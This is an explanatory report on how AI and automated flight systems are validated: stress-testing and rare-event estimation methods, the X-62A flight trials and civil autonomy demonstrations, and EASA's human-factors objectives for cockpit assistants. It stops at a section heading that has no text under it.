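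In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so a pilot following an ACAS X advisory to climb began from below the other aircraft. Other failures occurred only when a pilot turned unusually hard or manoeuvred against the advisory before obeying it. Lee and colleagues judged these very unlikely in practice.

The most important failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. In some encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages. ACAS X gave them all the same vertical rate, and they flew towards each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this design weakness and were working on it, but the search found it without being given a description of it.

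For the last two rows of the table, the search ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded encounters in which only one of them failed. Engineers could use the same method after retraining a network to look for situations that the old version handled but the new one does not. Lee and colleagues traced some of the ACAS X failures to the system alerting later than TCAS. Later alerting reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

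The simulated sensors had no noise and the simulated pilots always obeyed on time, so the search could not find failures that start with a bad altitude reading or a slow pilot.

### Stress-testing a flight management system

A flight management system turns a list of waypoints into a detailed path for the autopilot. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested the part that calculates the path in a commercial system under development. It is conventional software, but the method treats it as a sealed box, as it would a network. They counted a failure when the length of a turn in the output differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius. Each method had 5,000 runs between San Francisco and Los Angeles:

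| Method | Failures |
|---|---|
| Routes from a navigation database | 0 |
| Random waypoints and winds | 5 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its random sampling towards the runs that came closest to failing. Here it got stuck in one poor region.

The 4,394 failures come from a smaller number of faults, because once the search finds a failure it keeps making small changes to find likelier versions, and many of the results are nearly identical. A large share came from the same waypoint appearing twice in a row. In another failure, the waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the calculated turn ran some 3 nautical miles past the point where it should have ended. The number of different causes would be a better measure of the search than the number of failures, but someone has to sort the failures by cause first. The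 developers would also have to run each case on the full system to see whether the aircraft would fly the wrong path.

### Importance sampling

Adaptive stress testing gives engineers failures to fix but no failure rate. Importance sampling can provide the rate. The tester draws conditions from a distribution q that contains many more dangerous cases than the real distribution p, and then gives each run a weight to correct for this:

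estimated failure probability = (1/n) × Σ f(x) × p(x)/q(x)

The sum covers all n runs, x is the set of conditions in a run, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the sun shines into the camera on one approach in 1,000, and a runway detector fails on 10% of those approaches and on no others. Its failure probability is then 10⁻⁴ per approach. In 10,000 random simulations, the tester would expect ten approaches with sun in the camera and one failure, so the estimate could easily be zero or twice the true value.

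If the tester puts the sun in the camera on half the runs instead, each of those runs gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. About 500 of the 5,000 will fail:

estimate = (500 × 0.002) / 10,000 = 10⁻⁴

The typical error is now about 4%. Random simulation would need around 5 million runs to match it.

This works because the tester knew where the failures were. Suppose the detector also has a second weakness that nobody has noticed. Water covers the lens on a further 1 in 1,000 approaches, and the detector fails on 10% of those too, so the true failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the tester's new distribution includes a wet lens in only 1 run in 100,000, then 10,000 runs will probably contain none. The estimate stays at 10⁻⁴, half the true value, and the calculated error is still 4%. If a wet-lens failure does occur, its weight is 0.001/0.00001, or 100, and this one run raises the estimate to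 about 0.01, about 50 times the true value. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which concerns rare outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

Much recent research is about choosing q well. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) guides the choice with a fast approximation of the simulator, for use with simulators that need a lot of computing time. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines several sampling distributions, which helps when failures occur in several separate regions. Its estimates were accurate for probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵. The limit for catastrophic failures is 10,000 times lower than 10⁻⁵.

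*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a limit on the estimate's error that holds for a finite number of runs. A regulator would find this more useful than a guarantee that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of runs grows.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation splits one very small probability into several larger ones, which are easier to estimate. Mishra, Maskell and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation*, apply it to aircraft that come within 500 feet of each other. With invented distances, it goes like this:

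1. Simulate 1,000 random encounters and sort them by how close the aircraft came. If the closest 100 all passed within 5,000 feet, the probability of passing within 5,000 feet is about 0.1.
2. Make small random changes to those 100 encounters until there are 1,000 new ones, and reject any change that takes the aircraft more than 5,000 feet apart.
3. Sort again. If the closest 100 now pass within 3,000 feet, then about a tenth of the encounters within 5,000 feet are also within 3,000 feet.
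4. Repeat until the distance reaches 500 feet.

The final probability is the product of the steps:

P(within 500 ft) = P(within 5,000 ft) × P(within 3,000 ft, given within 5,000 ft) × …

Five steps, each with a probability of 0.1, give an estimate of 10⁻⁵ after about 5,000 simulations. If the steps were independent, the typical error would be about 21%, and random simulation would need 2.2 million runs to match that accuracy. In practice the error is larger, because each new encounter resembles the one it came from.

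The changes in the second step must also reflect how common each condition really is, which is easy to get wrong. Mishra and colleagues illustrate the method by estimating the chance that a random point, scattered around the centre of a square, lands in a small circle off to one side. Their two-step run gives about 2%, but the true probability is about 0.025%. The likely cause is that the algorithm, as printed, favours points near the circle instead of points that are common in the original scatter. Developers should therefore test any such program on a problem with a known answer first.

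Subset simulation also needs a measure of how close each run came to failure. Distance works well for aircraft, but it is harder to measure how close a runway detector came to choosing the taxiway, since its error may be 1 m in one image and 150 m in the next, with no intermediate values.

Conditions such as low cloud and poor visibility are often related, and an estimate that treats them as independent will be wrong. Stefani and colleagues cite work by Höhndorf and colleagues that combines subset simulation with vine copulas, which are statistical models of how parameters vary together. Engineers have to measure these relationships, and each parameter they add creates more of them.

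### Bayesian safety validation of a runway detector

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested a prototype neural network that finds the runway for an autonomous aircraft. They varied only the approach angle (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). The flight simulator X-Plane generated an image for each pair of values, and a test counted as a failure if the network did not find the runway in it.

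Their method fits a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that predicts the outcome at untested points from tested points nearby, and also gives its own uncertainty. In each round, the program chooses three new points to simulate:

- one where the prediction is most uncertain, to look for unknown failures
- one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, to locate it more exactly
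- one inside the predicted failure region, where the conditions are likely in service

After 333 rounds the program had run 999 simulations, and the network had failed to detect the runway in 571 of them. To estimate the failure probability, Moss and colleagues used the fitted model to predict success or failure at each of 250,000 points on a grid of the two parameters, then weighted each point by how often it should occur. They assumed that approach angles average 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the detector is needed more often close to the runway. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or about one image in 170. At that rate, random simulation would have found about six failures in 999 runs.

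Nobody knows the true failure probability of this detector, so the best evidence for the method comes from three artificial problems with known answers, where the estimates were all within 1% of the truth. Another experiment shows why the program needs all three kinds of point. On a problem with two separate failure regions, a version that only refined the boundary produced failures in 41% of its runs, but its estimate was off by 94%. With all three kinds, fewer runs produced failures, but the error was under 4%.

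Two parameters are very few for testing a runway detector. Adding weather, time of day and roll angle would expand the same grid to about 31 trillion points, so a developer would need a different way to calculate the estimate. The result also excludes any failure in which the network detects a runway but marks its corners in the wrong place. In 2023, Moss and colleagues were using the method to supplement the usual software tests as evidence for FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

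### Generative models that propose failures

Most searches find one failure and then look nearby, so their results tend to be alike. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise step by step into a realistic sequence of events that ends in failure, may give more variety. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained one to generate collisions for a self-driving car at a four-way intersection. It produced many kinds of realistic failures and needed no outside data and only modest computing power. But an intersection is a much smaller problem than a landing approach in changing weather, and the model's failures can only be as realistic as the simulator used to train it.

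*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) links this approach to importance sampling. A second model scores how close each scenario is to failure, and the search samples scenarios with higher scores more often. In the simplest form of tilting, each point multiplies a scenario's probability by e relative to a scenario with no points, so three points make it about 20 times as likely. Because this factor is known, testers can in principle divide it out to estimate a failure rate. The scores only have to rank scenarios reasonably well for the search to find more failures, but an accurate failure rate also requires correct weights for undoing the tilting.

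### Cases a search would miss

A search can vary only what somebody has put into the simulator. Developers therefore need cases from elsewhere, and there are good sources.

*Incidents and service records.* Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues a resolution advisory, it broadcasts a report. Katz and colleagues explain that regulators, airlines and researchers collect these reports, along with the tracks of nearby aircraft. These groups have used the data to find problems with TCAS, and the developers of ACAS X used the findings to reduce unwanted alerts where the TCAS rules did not suit the layout of the airspace. Accidents can also expose a limit of an encounter model. The radar-based model does not cover altitudes below 500 feet, so a search using it could not have produced the 2025 collision over the Potomac, which happened at about 300 feet.

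In expert hazard analysis, engineers ask what would happen if each output of the system were missing, late or wrong, and what could cause that. For a runway detector, they might think of a camera that a mechanic has refitted at a slight angle, or a closed runway with a large cross painted on it. A search can find these cases only if someone has added them to the simulator. Experts are also needed after the search, to judge which of the failures it found could happen in service.

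Recorded flights contain real combinations of weather, traffic and pilot behaviour that nobody would think to invent. But most flights are uneventful, and the routes from the navigation database produced no failures in 5,000 runs of the flight management software. A search that starts from a recorded flight and makes small changes, such as adding a gust or delaying a turn, may work better.

When a test case comes from a real failure, engineers should first try to reproduce the failure in the simulator. If the simulated system does not fail, the simulator is missing something. If it does, they can search similar conditions for related failures and then run the case on every later version of the system.

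These sources are poor evidence of how often failures occur. Ten reports of a detector losing the runway in rain could come from 100 rainy approaches or from 100,000.

### What a search that finds nothing proves

When a search finds no failures, a different search, a different simulator or more computing might still find one. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft situations, adaptive stress testing found no near mid-air collision. Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether none was possible or the search missed it. They found more near mid-air collisions when they gave the search more time, so some of the 82 situations may have needed a longer search.

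Random simulation is better than guided search for estimating the probability of failure. A million random runs without a failure give an upper limit on that probability, but only if the runs are independent and conditions occur in them as often as in reality. A guided search deliberately breaks this requirement, so it doesn't provide such a limit. A formal proof is needed to rule out a failure completely, and it covers only the mathematical model.

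A search that finds no failures can still be useful evidence if the developer shows that the search is good at finding them. For example, the developer can plant known faults in a copy of the system and count how many the search finds. Finding nothing in the real system is much more reassuring if the same search found 19 out of 20 planted faults, though real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. A count of the operating conditions searched would also help, since a search that covered only a small part of the operational design domain provides little evidence about the rest.

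### When the assumed probabilities are wrong

Like the weighted failure rate in the previous section, all these estimates depend on how often the conditions occur in service. If the frequency used is wrong, running more simulations narrows the margin of error but does not correct the estimate.

A small error in the assumed distribution of conditions can cause a large error in the estimated probability of a rare failure. If the runway detector failed on every approach steeper than 4.5 degrees, the distribution that Moss and colleagues assumed would give a failure probability of 0.13%. With a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees instead of 0.5, the probability would be 0.62%, almost five times as high. A few dozen recorded approaches would not be enough to distinguish reliably between the two standard deviations.

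Sequences of disturbances are even more sensitive to errors in the assumed probabilities, because the errors multiply. If an engineer underestimates the probability of each of ten disturbances by half, the estimate for the whole sequence is about 1,000 times too low. Ignoring persistence can cause a larger error. Ten strong gusts in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, have a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁰ if they are independent. But if each strong gust has a 0.8 probability of being followed by another, the combined probability is about 0.013.

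Lee and colleagues reproduce results for ACAS X and TCAS on three sets of simulated encounters, which show how much the choice of encounters matters:

| Encounter set | Encounters | Near mid-air collisions per encounter, TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.18 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.36 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.63 × 10⁻⁴ | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.11 × 10⁻² | 1.87 × 10⁻² | 54% |

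The probability for ACAS X is more than 100 times higher on one set than on another. ACAS X does better than TCAS on all three sets, though the size of the improvement ranges from 17% to 54%. This suggests that simulation is more reliable for deciding which of two systems is safer than for estimating the absolute failure rate of either one.

A developer can at least show how much the estimated failure probability depends on the assumed frequencies. With Bayesian safety validation, the developer can change these frequencies and recalculate the probability without running the simulator again, because the fitted model already covers the whole range of angles and distances. Moss and colleagues recommend learning the frequencies from recorded flights, which would make the estimate more realistic but would leave the rarest conditions with the least data.

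## How are flight trials run, and what have they shown?

In a flight trial, a crew takes the AI through a list of planned manoeuvres, starting with the mildest, while a safety pilot stands ready to take over. Engineers compare the recordings with the simulator before they allow harder manoeuvres. Such trials have shown that learned software can fly a fighter through a mock dogfight, but not how often these systems fail, mainly because the organisations running the trials rarely publish the number of attempts or takeovers.

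### From a test point to the next flight

A test point is one manoeuvre in stated conditions, such as "AI steers an approach from 5 km, crosswind below 5 knots, go around at 500 feet". The crew needs an approved test plan and risk plan before flying it. For the risk plan, the FAA wants the team to estimate how likely each hazard is, choose mitigations and emergency procedures, and then rate the test's overall risk. The risk before mitigation determines who has to sign, so a team can't avoid senior scrutiny of a dangerous test by promising precautions.

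Flight-test organizations differ in how they rate hazards. Purvis (2022), in *Textron Aviation Flight Test Safety Risk Management*, notes that Textron, which makes the Cessna Citation, rated hazards only after taking precautions into account, contrary to the FAA's order. Textron always requires those precautions, however.

For a network that steers towards a runway, a sensible build-up might be:

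1. The network runs during ordinary approaches, and engineers only record its output.
2. It steers the aircraft at 3,000 feet, using simulated images of a runway.
3. It steers real approaches in calm, clear weather. The pilot goes around at 500 feet, and on later flights at 200 and then 50.
4. It lands.
5. The crew adds crosswind, low sun and a wet runway, first one at a time and then together.

The pilot needs enough height to recover at every step. Suppose the network suddenly pushes the nose down and the aircraft sinks at 2,000 feet per minute, or about 33 feet per second. If the pilot takes three seconds to notice and take over, the aircraft loses about 100 feet, and perhaps 30 more while levelling out. Losing that much height is acceptable at 500 feet but would be fatal at 50, so the crew needs an automatic limit that disconnects the network sooner than the pilot can.

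Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, built a monitor meant to warn before the aircraft breaks a limit during a manoeuvre in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other. They simulated aircraft with slightly different handling until 50 runs had exceeded 0.5 g sideways. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and checks whether that state looks more like the unsafe runs or the safe ones. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold so that the monitor misses no more than a chosen share of unsafe runs. With 50 unsafe runs, the smallest share it can guarantee without sounding the alarm all the time is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

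The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft behaves like one of the simulated ones, and Feldman and colleagues tested the monitor only in simulation. A quarter of a second is roughly how long a person takes to react to a simple signal, which leaves no time to recover the aircraft. The method may be more useful for triggering an automatic disconnection.

After landing, engineers start the simulator from the recorded state and look for the point where the simulation diverges from the flight. They can also simulate what would have happened if the pilot had not taken over. If the pilot took over in 6 of 100 approaches, the trial doesn't show how many of those six would have ended badly. Continuing them in simulation might suggest that four would have been fine, although that depends on the simulator being accurate in unusual situations.

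*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* shows why flight trial results should include pilot takeovers. In two of its six flights at a stationary virtual target, the pilot interrupted the learned controller by switching modes just before the aircraft reached the target. In another, the throttle dropped as soon as the controller took over and needed 0.7 seconds to recover. Without these details, the paper could have reported six successful engagements, and readers would not have known that only four ran without interruption.

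### Flying unproven software on the X-62A

The best-known trials use the X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 from the first section, but earlier aircraft had also flown with neural networks in their controls. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes NASA flights from 2006 to 2008 that tested a network that kept learning in the air. The network improved pitch control when the aircraft was damaged, but the project also exposed unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions. NASA's next project, which began in 2009, placed more emphasis on verification.

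The X-62A has a system of "safety trips" that protects it even if the AI behaves badly. According to The Air Current, the system dates from the 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, told The Air Current that things still look as if they are going wrong for a moment after a trip, then slowly improve. Because of this protection, the school rated every AI flight as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

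The safety trips stay the same whichever agent (the program that flies the aircraft) is running, so engineers don't have to prove each new agent safe before it flies. This let the teams change the AI quickly. An airliner maker couldn't do the same, because passengers would depend on the AI every day and there would be no test pilot ready to take over if it failed.

AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December for two programmes. The Air Force Research Laboratory's agents fought a simulated opponent from beyond visual range. In the Air Combat Evolution programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, agents fought simulated opponents at close range. ASDNews' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) gives Lockheed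 Martin's figure of more than 17 hours under AI control.

Four organisations supplied agents for DARPA's flights, and crews tested the agents from various starting positions. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations. It doesn't give the size of those differences, which would have been one of the most useful results for judging the simulator.

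### How the software changed between flights

DARPA's programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, the flights took place in three test periods, and engineers reprogrammed the agents nearly every day.

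Shield AI, which supplied one of the agents, describes the process in *Autonomy for the World*. Its agent learned by reinforcement learning, fighting millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of steadily better opponents. It then had to pass simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests. The benchmarks for live flight included killing the opponent in more than 90% of matches that began from an attacking position and dying in fewer than 10% of those that began on the defensive. Engineers also checked how smoothly it moved the controls and how well it aimed.

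Those thresholds measure fighting skill. Losing one mock dogfight in ten does not endanger anyone, so the safety standards had to be separate. Shield AI lists two of the limits that would stop an engagement: going below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

On early flights, pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively before a gun attack. They suggested a rule linking closing speed to distance, and engineers added it to the agent's training. Shield AI says that precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no figures. The example shows that flights can reveal what training left out. An agent that learns only from winning has no reason to avoid an approach that alarms the other pilot unless its training accounts for that.

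Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the early simulations also had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. The agents consistently beat human pilots in those simulations, perhaps partly with manoeuvres that could have damaged a real F-16. Developers added structural limits before the live flights.

The nearly daily changes over the 21 flights helped development but make the flights hard to use as evidence of reliability. As with service experience, a failure-free flight is evidence mainly about the version that flew.

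### The dogfights

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. Crews began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished by flying nose to nose. Kohler reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart, and a safety pilot could have done very little about a late mistake. Protection had to come from the earlier steps, the separation rules and the automatic limits.

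Published accounts differ on some details. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the speed as Mach 2 and says the 21 flights came before the dogfights, while the Air Force counts 21 in total. They agree that the safety pilots never had to take over from the AI. The War Zone quotes a speaker in DARPA's video who says the agents didn't break any of the training rules.

This is a real achievement, because dogfighting is dangerous even for experienced pilots. But the statement about takeovers covers only those by pilots, and the safety trips can also disconnect an agent automatically. None of these accounts gives the number of automatic disconnections. That number matters because an agent could trip the limits 20 times without a pilot ever taking over.

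Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials withheld the win/loss record of the dogfights for national security reasons. Fortune (2024) later reported that there had been about two dozen more AI dogfight flights by May 2024 and that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots. It doesn't give the number of fights behind that claim, and winning would be weak evidence of safety. Col. James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said at the time that there was no civil or military route to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems.

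### Live sensors in 2026

The dogfighting agents received much of their information in a ready-to-use form. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, reports that the X-62A trials did not include real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents or any mission other than air-to-air combat.

Lockheed Martin's Have Remy project extended flight trials to missile evasion. The Aviationist (2026) reports that agents trained on billions of simulated missions flew more than 100 test points, and that engineers used the flight data to correct the simulation and sent updates to the aircraft within hours. Lockheed says this demonstrated robust transfer from simulation to flight, but The Aviationist couldn't establish whether the team repeatedly retrained and reflew the agent or trained it once before flying it. If the team did retrain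 it, the later test points would be weak evidence of how well the original simulation had prepared the agent.

In the HAVE HEAT tests of April 2026, an infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a real T-38 jet, and an AI agent used the data to fly into an intercept position. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) notes that earlier tests relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs.

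Real sensor data can be late, noisy or missing, so this is a harder test of the whole chain than a simulated target.

Lockheed concludes that its AI can do this "effectively and reliably", but the 27 intercepts are much better evidence that it is effective than that it is reliable. If there were only 27 attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as 10.5%, at 95% confidence. If there were 40, about a third failed. Lockheed doesn't give the number of attempts, the weather, or how hard the T-38 tried to escape.

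A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another supplier's agent on the aircraft and tested stricter rules to keep agents within limits set by the operator. Kohler says in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the teams completed all ground testing for both projects within three months, but gives no results for the rules.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* discloses much more about a similar system. Over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to push the X-62A past limits on altitude, position and g-force, while software blended in corrections. The paper reports success at all 14 test points. Its graphs also show the g-force exceeding its limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. Near the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as the pilot's inputs and the software's corrections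 opposed each other.

The score of 14 out of 14 depends on the criterion used. The aircraft stayed inside its altitude and position limits, and slightly exceeding 4 g is harmless in an F-16. If the criterion had been "never exceeds the commanded limit", some of the same test points would have failed. Developers should set the criterion before the flight and publish it with the score.

### Civil and transport trials

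Most public information about recent civil and transport trials comes from the companies themselves, through reports such as CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* on Merlin Labs, AirPro News' *Joby Aviation Completes First Autonomous US Transcontinental Flight* (2026), AVweb's coverage of Reliable Robotics, and Anews' coverage of Beacon AI.

| Trial | What the system did | Learned component | Reported conditions | Reported interventions or failures |
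|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin, Cessna Caravan | Handled radio calls, turns, approach and landing | Language processing for the radio, otherwise not stated | Slight crosswind, mock controller | None given |
| Reliable Robotics, Cessna Caravan, October 2026 | Cargo demonstration under a remote pilot | Not stated | Albuquerque's main airport | None given |
| Joby, September 2026 | Flew from California to North Carolina | Not stated | 3,199 miles | No control inputs from the safety pilot |
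| Beacon AI, KC-46A tankers | Advised the crew | "AI-powered", method not stated | Five flights from three airfields | None given |

An "autonomous" aircraft doesn't necessarily use machine learning. A conventional autopilot with enough extra rules can taxi, take off, follow a route and land. Engineers may therefore learn a lot about automation from these flights but very little about how to test a neural network.

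Merlin is the only one of the four with a clearly identified learned function. On CNN's flight, the system listened to a mock controller and replied by radio, but it began the turn only after the test pilot said "Authorize". This is a good precaution, but it means that a count of pilot takeovers would miss some errors, such as a misheard heading that the pilot declines to authorise. Merlin says it has made hundreds of test flights. To judge the speech system, we would need to know how many instructions it heard and how many it got wrong, preferably with real controllers, strong accents and a noisy frequency.

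The FAA did not announce how long the Reliable Robotics flight lasted or whether a safety pilot was aboard. The company had flown a Caravan with nobody on board in 2023, which is stronger evidence of confidence in the system, but one flight can't show much about the system's failure rate.

Joby's claim of no control inputs is more informative than most because it covers interventions. But nearly all of a 3,199-mile journey is cruise, which autopilots have handled for decades. If the trip had ten legs, it tested ten landings, and ten successful landings are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Doubling the length of each leg would double the distance without testing any more landings.

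Beacon AI's assistant, Murdock, reads aircraft data and advises the crew but can't move the controls. Its 20 hours on three operational tankers show that it can run outside a test aircraft. If it had made no errors, those hours would support an error rate below about one error every seven hours. A better measure would be the number of useful, wrong and missed warnings.

### Landing by camera

In its ATTOL project, which ended in 2020, Airbus tested an A350-1000 airliner that used cameras and image recognition to take off and land automatically. Airbus reported more than 500 test flights, of which about 450 collected video for developing the algorithms. Only six tested the autonomous functions, with five take-offs and landings on each.

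Thirty successful landings would put the failure rate below about 10%. A reader who mistook the headline figure of 500 flights for 500 successful tests would put it below 0.6%. The 450 data flights provided the varied images the network needed to learn from, but they can't count as tests because the network didn't yet exist in its final form.

Daedalean's flights for the FAA research project tested a narrower function, because the detector's output went only to a display. Such flights can measure how accurately the network finds a runway through a real camera but, like replay, they can't show how its errors would change the flight path.

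### Garmin Autoland as a comparison

Garmin's Emergency Autoland is conventional software, but it does more than most of the learned systems described here. A passenger can start it by pressing a button if the pilot becomes incapacitated, or it can start automatically when the pilot stops responding. It then chooses an airport, flies there, makes the emergency calls and lands. The FAA first certified it in 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop.

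Textron is now adding Garmin's Autoland to three new versions of its Citation jets, and Garmin expects certification on all three in 2027. AVweb reports more than 1,220 flight-test hours for the three, nearly 1,100 of them on the CJ4. Those hours cover the whole aircraft programme, including hot-weather flights, electrical tests and work on landing and braking, so they are almost no guide to how many times Autoland has landed a Citation.

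The CJ4 has completed at least one successful Autoland test. The smaller M2 was approaching tests in which the crew simulates an emergency in flight and the system must pick an airport and land. Garmin has Autoland on more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models, but the M2 needs its own tests because its controls, brakes and handling are different. A learned landing system would probably need at least as much work for each new type, and possibly more if the camera sits in a different place.

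In December 2025, Autoland landed a King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. Garmin called this the system's first complete use in an actual emergency. Two pilots were aboard, and the operator said they were not incapacitated. The system had engaged automatically, and they chose to leave it on. The landing showed that the whole sequence can work outside a planned test, but one success is a very small sample, even with 2,500 systems installed. The case for Autoland rests much more on certification tests and on rules that engineers can inspect.

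### What a count of successes leaves out

Suppose two companies each announce 50 successful automatic landings:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts | 50 | 80 |
| Pilot takeovers | 0 | 30 |
| Attempts in low sun or strong crosswind | 25 | 0 |

Companies A and B could issue identical press releases despite their different trial results. Company B's pilots had to take over in 37.5% of attempts, even in easy weather. If all of Company A's landings used the same software, its record puts its failure rate below 5.8% for the mix of conditions it flew and below 11.3% for the difficult ones.

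A low number of takeovers doesn't always mean the system performed well. Pilots who trust the system may let it continue longer, while cautious ones step in before they know whether anything is wrong. Two crews could therefore report different rates for the same software. To make the figures comparable, developers would have to publish the automatic disconnections, the reason for each interruption and the rules for taking over.

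Public demonstrations are an especially poor sample of how AI would perform in service. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A while AI flew it. Johns Hopkins APL, which helped to prepare the flight, says the team had been running tests for it since April. Testing beforehand was responsible with a passenger aboard, but the AI was flying a task its developers had just rehearsed, on a day they had chosen, and an aircraft in service gets neither advantage.

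## How is the AI tested together with its pilots?

Engineers put crews in a simulator and compare how they perform with good advice, with deliberately wrong advice and with none. Such experiments can show whether the AI's advice usually helps and how often crews make mistakes by following it. Few results for cockpit assistants are public so far, and the designs of two of the larger recent trials were announced before their findings.

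### How a good adviser can make a crew worse

An adviser that picks a suitable diversion airport 98 times in 100 when tested alone may still not help pilots in the cockpit. Its recommendation may appear after the crew has turned towards somewhere else, or during a radio call. A page of text during an engine fire adds work when the pilots have the least time for it. Pilots who have seen many false warnings may ignore a correct one. If a system managing the approach suddenly hands back control, the pilots need time to work out what the aircraft is doing.

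Pilots can also trust the adviser too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. In aviation, people have overlooked problems that a conventional automated system failed to flag, and have acted on its incorrect advice. In an experiment the report describes, 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions on a labelling task, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. The extra effort probably matters in a cockpit too, because a pilot may be able to accept a recommended airport by pressing one button but have to check weather, fuel and runway length elsewhere before rejecting it.

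The safety of Collins's cruise-altitude adviser depends on how many of its errors pilots catch. If it were wrong 2% of the time and pilots caught 90% of its errors, they would follow wrong advice 0.2% of the time. But pilots who have seen hundreds of good recommendations might catch only half of the errors, and would then follow wrong advice 1% of the time, five times as often.

### EASA's human-factors objectives

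In its concept paper, EASA asks for more evidence as the AI takes on more of the crew's work:

| Level | What the AI does | Example | Main human-factors guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds information without changing how the crew works | Highlighting nearby traffic | Existing cockpit design rules |
| 1B | Helps the pilot decide | Suggesting a diversion airport | Explanations (EXP-10 to EXP-19) |
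| 2A | Carries out tasks agreed in advance | Setting up the aircraft for an approach | Explanations, interaction, errors and failures |
| 2B | Works towards a shared goal and can renegotiate tasks | Virtual co-pilot | All of these, plus teaming |

The existing rule for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1302, requires a cockpit that helps crews avoid errors and manage the ones they still make. According to its guidance, nobody can predict the probability of a crew error, so the rule has no equivalent of the one-in-a-billion ceiling.

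At level 1B, the explanation must let the pilot judge whether the advice is appropriate. EASA wants developers to decide how detailed the explanation should be and when it should appear, because a long one loses its value in an emergency. Pilots also need procedures for when the system reports that conditions are outside the operational design domain.

The objectives for teaming are more ambitious. They include:

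- proposing a better plan when the crew's plan is poor, and accepting a refusal (HF-05)
- detecting a poor decision under time pressure, and alerting the pilot (HF-07)
- noticing that the pilot has misunderstood a spoken message (HF-11 and HF-12)
- keeping quiet while the pilot is busy with something else (HF-14)
- offering another way to communicate when speech recognition deteriorates, since muting it is not enough (HF-21)
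- diagnosing a failure and helping the crew to deal with it (HF-31 to HF-33)

HF-07 looks particularly hard to test. EASA points out that a decision can be judged only on the information the pilot had at the time, so experts would have to assess each decision without knowing how the flight ended. Testers would also need to count false alarms, because an assistant could detect every poor decision by questioning all of them.

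EASA expects user trials with a broad range of people, but it gives no minimum number of pilots and no pass mark.

### A simulator experiment from start to finish

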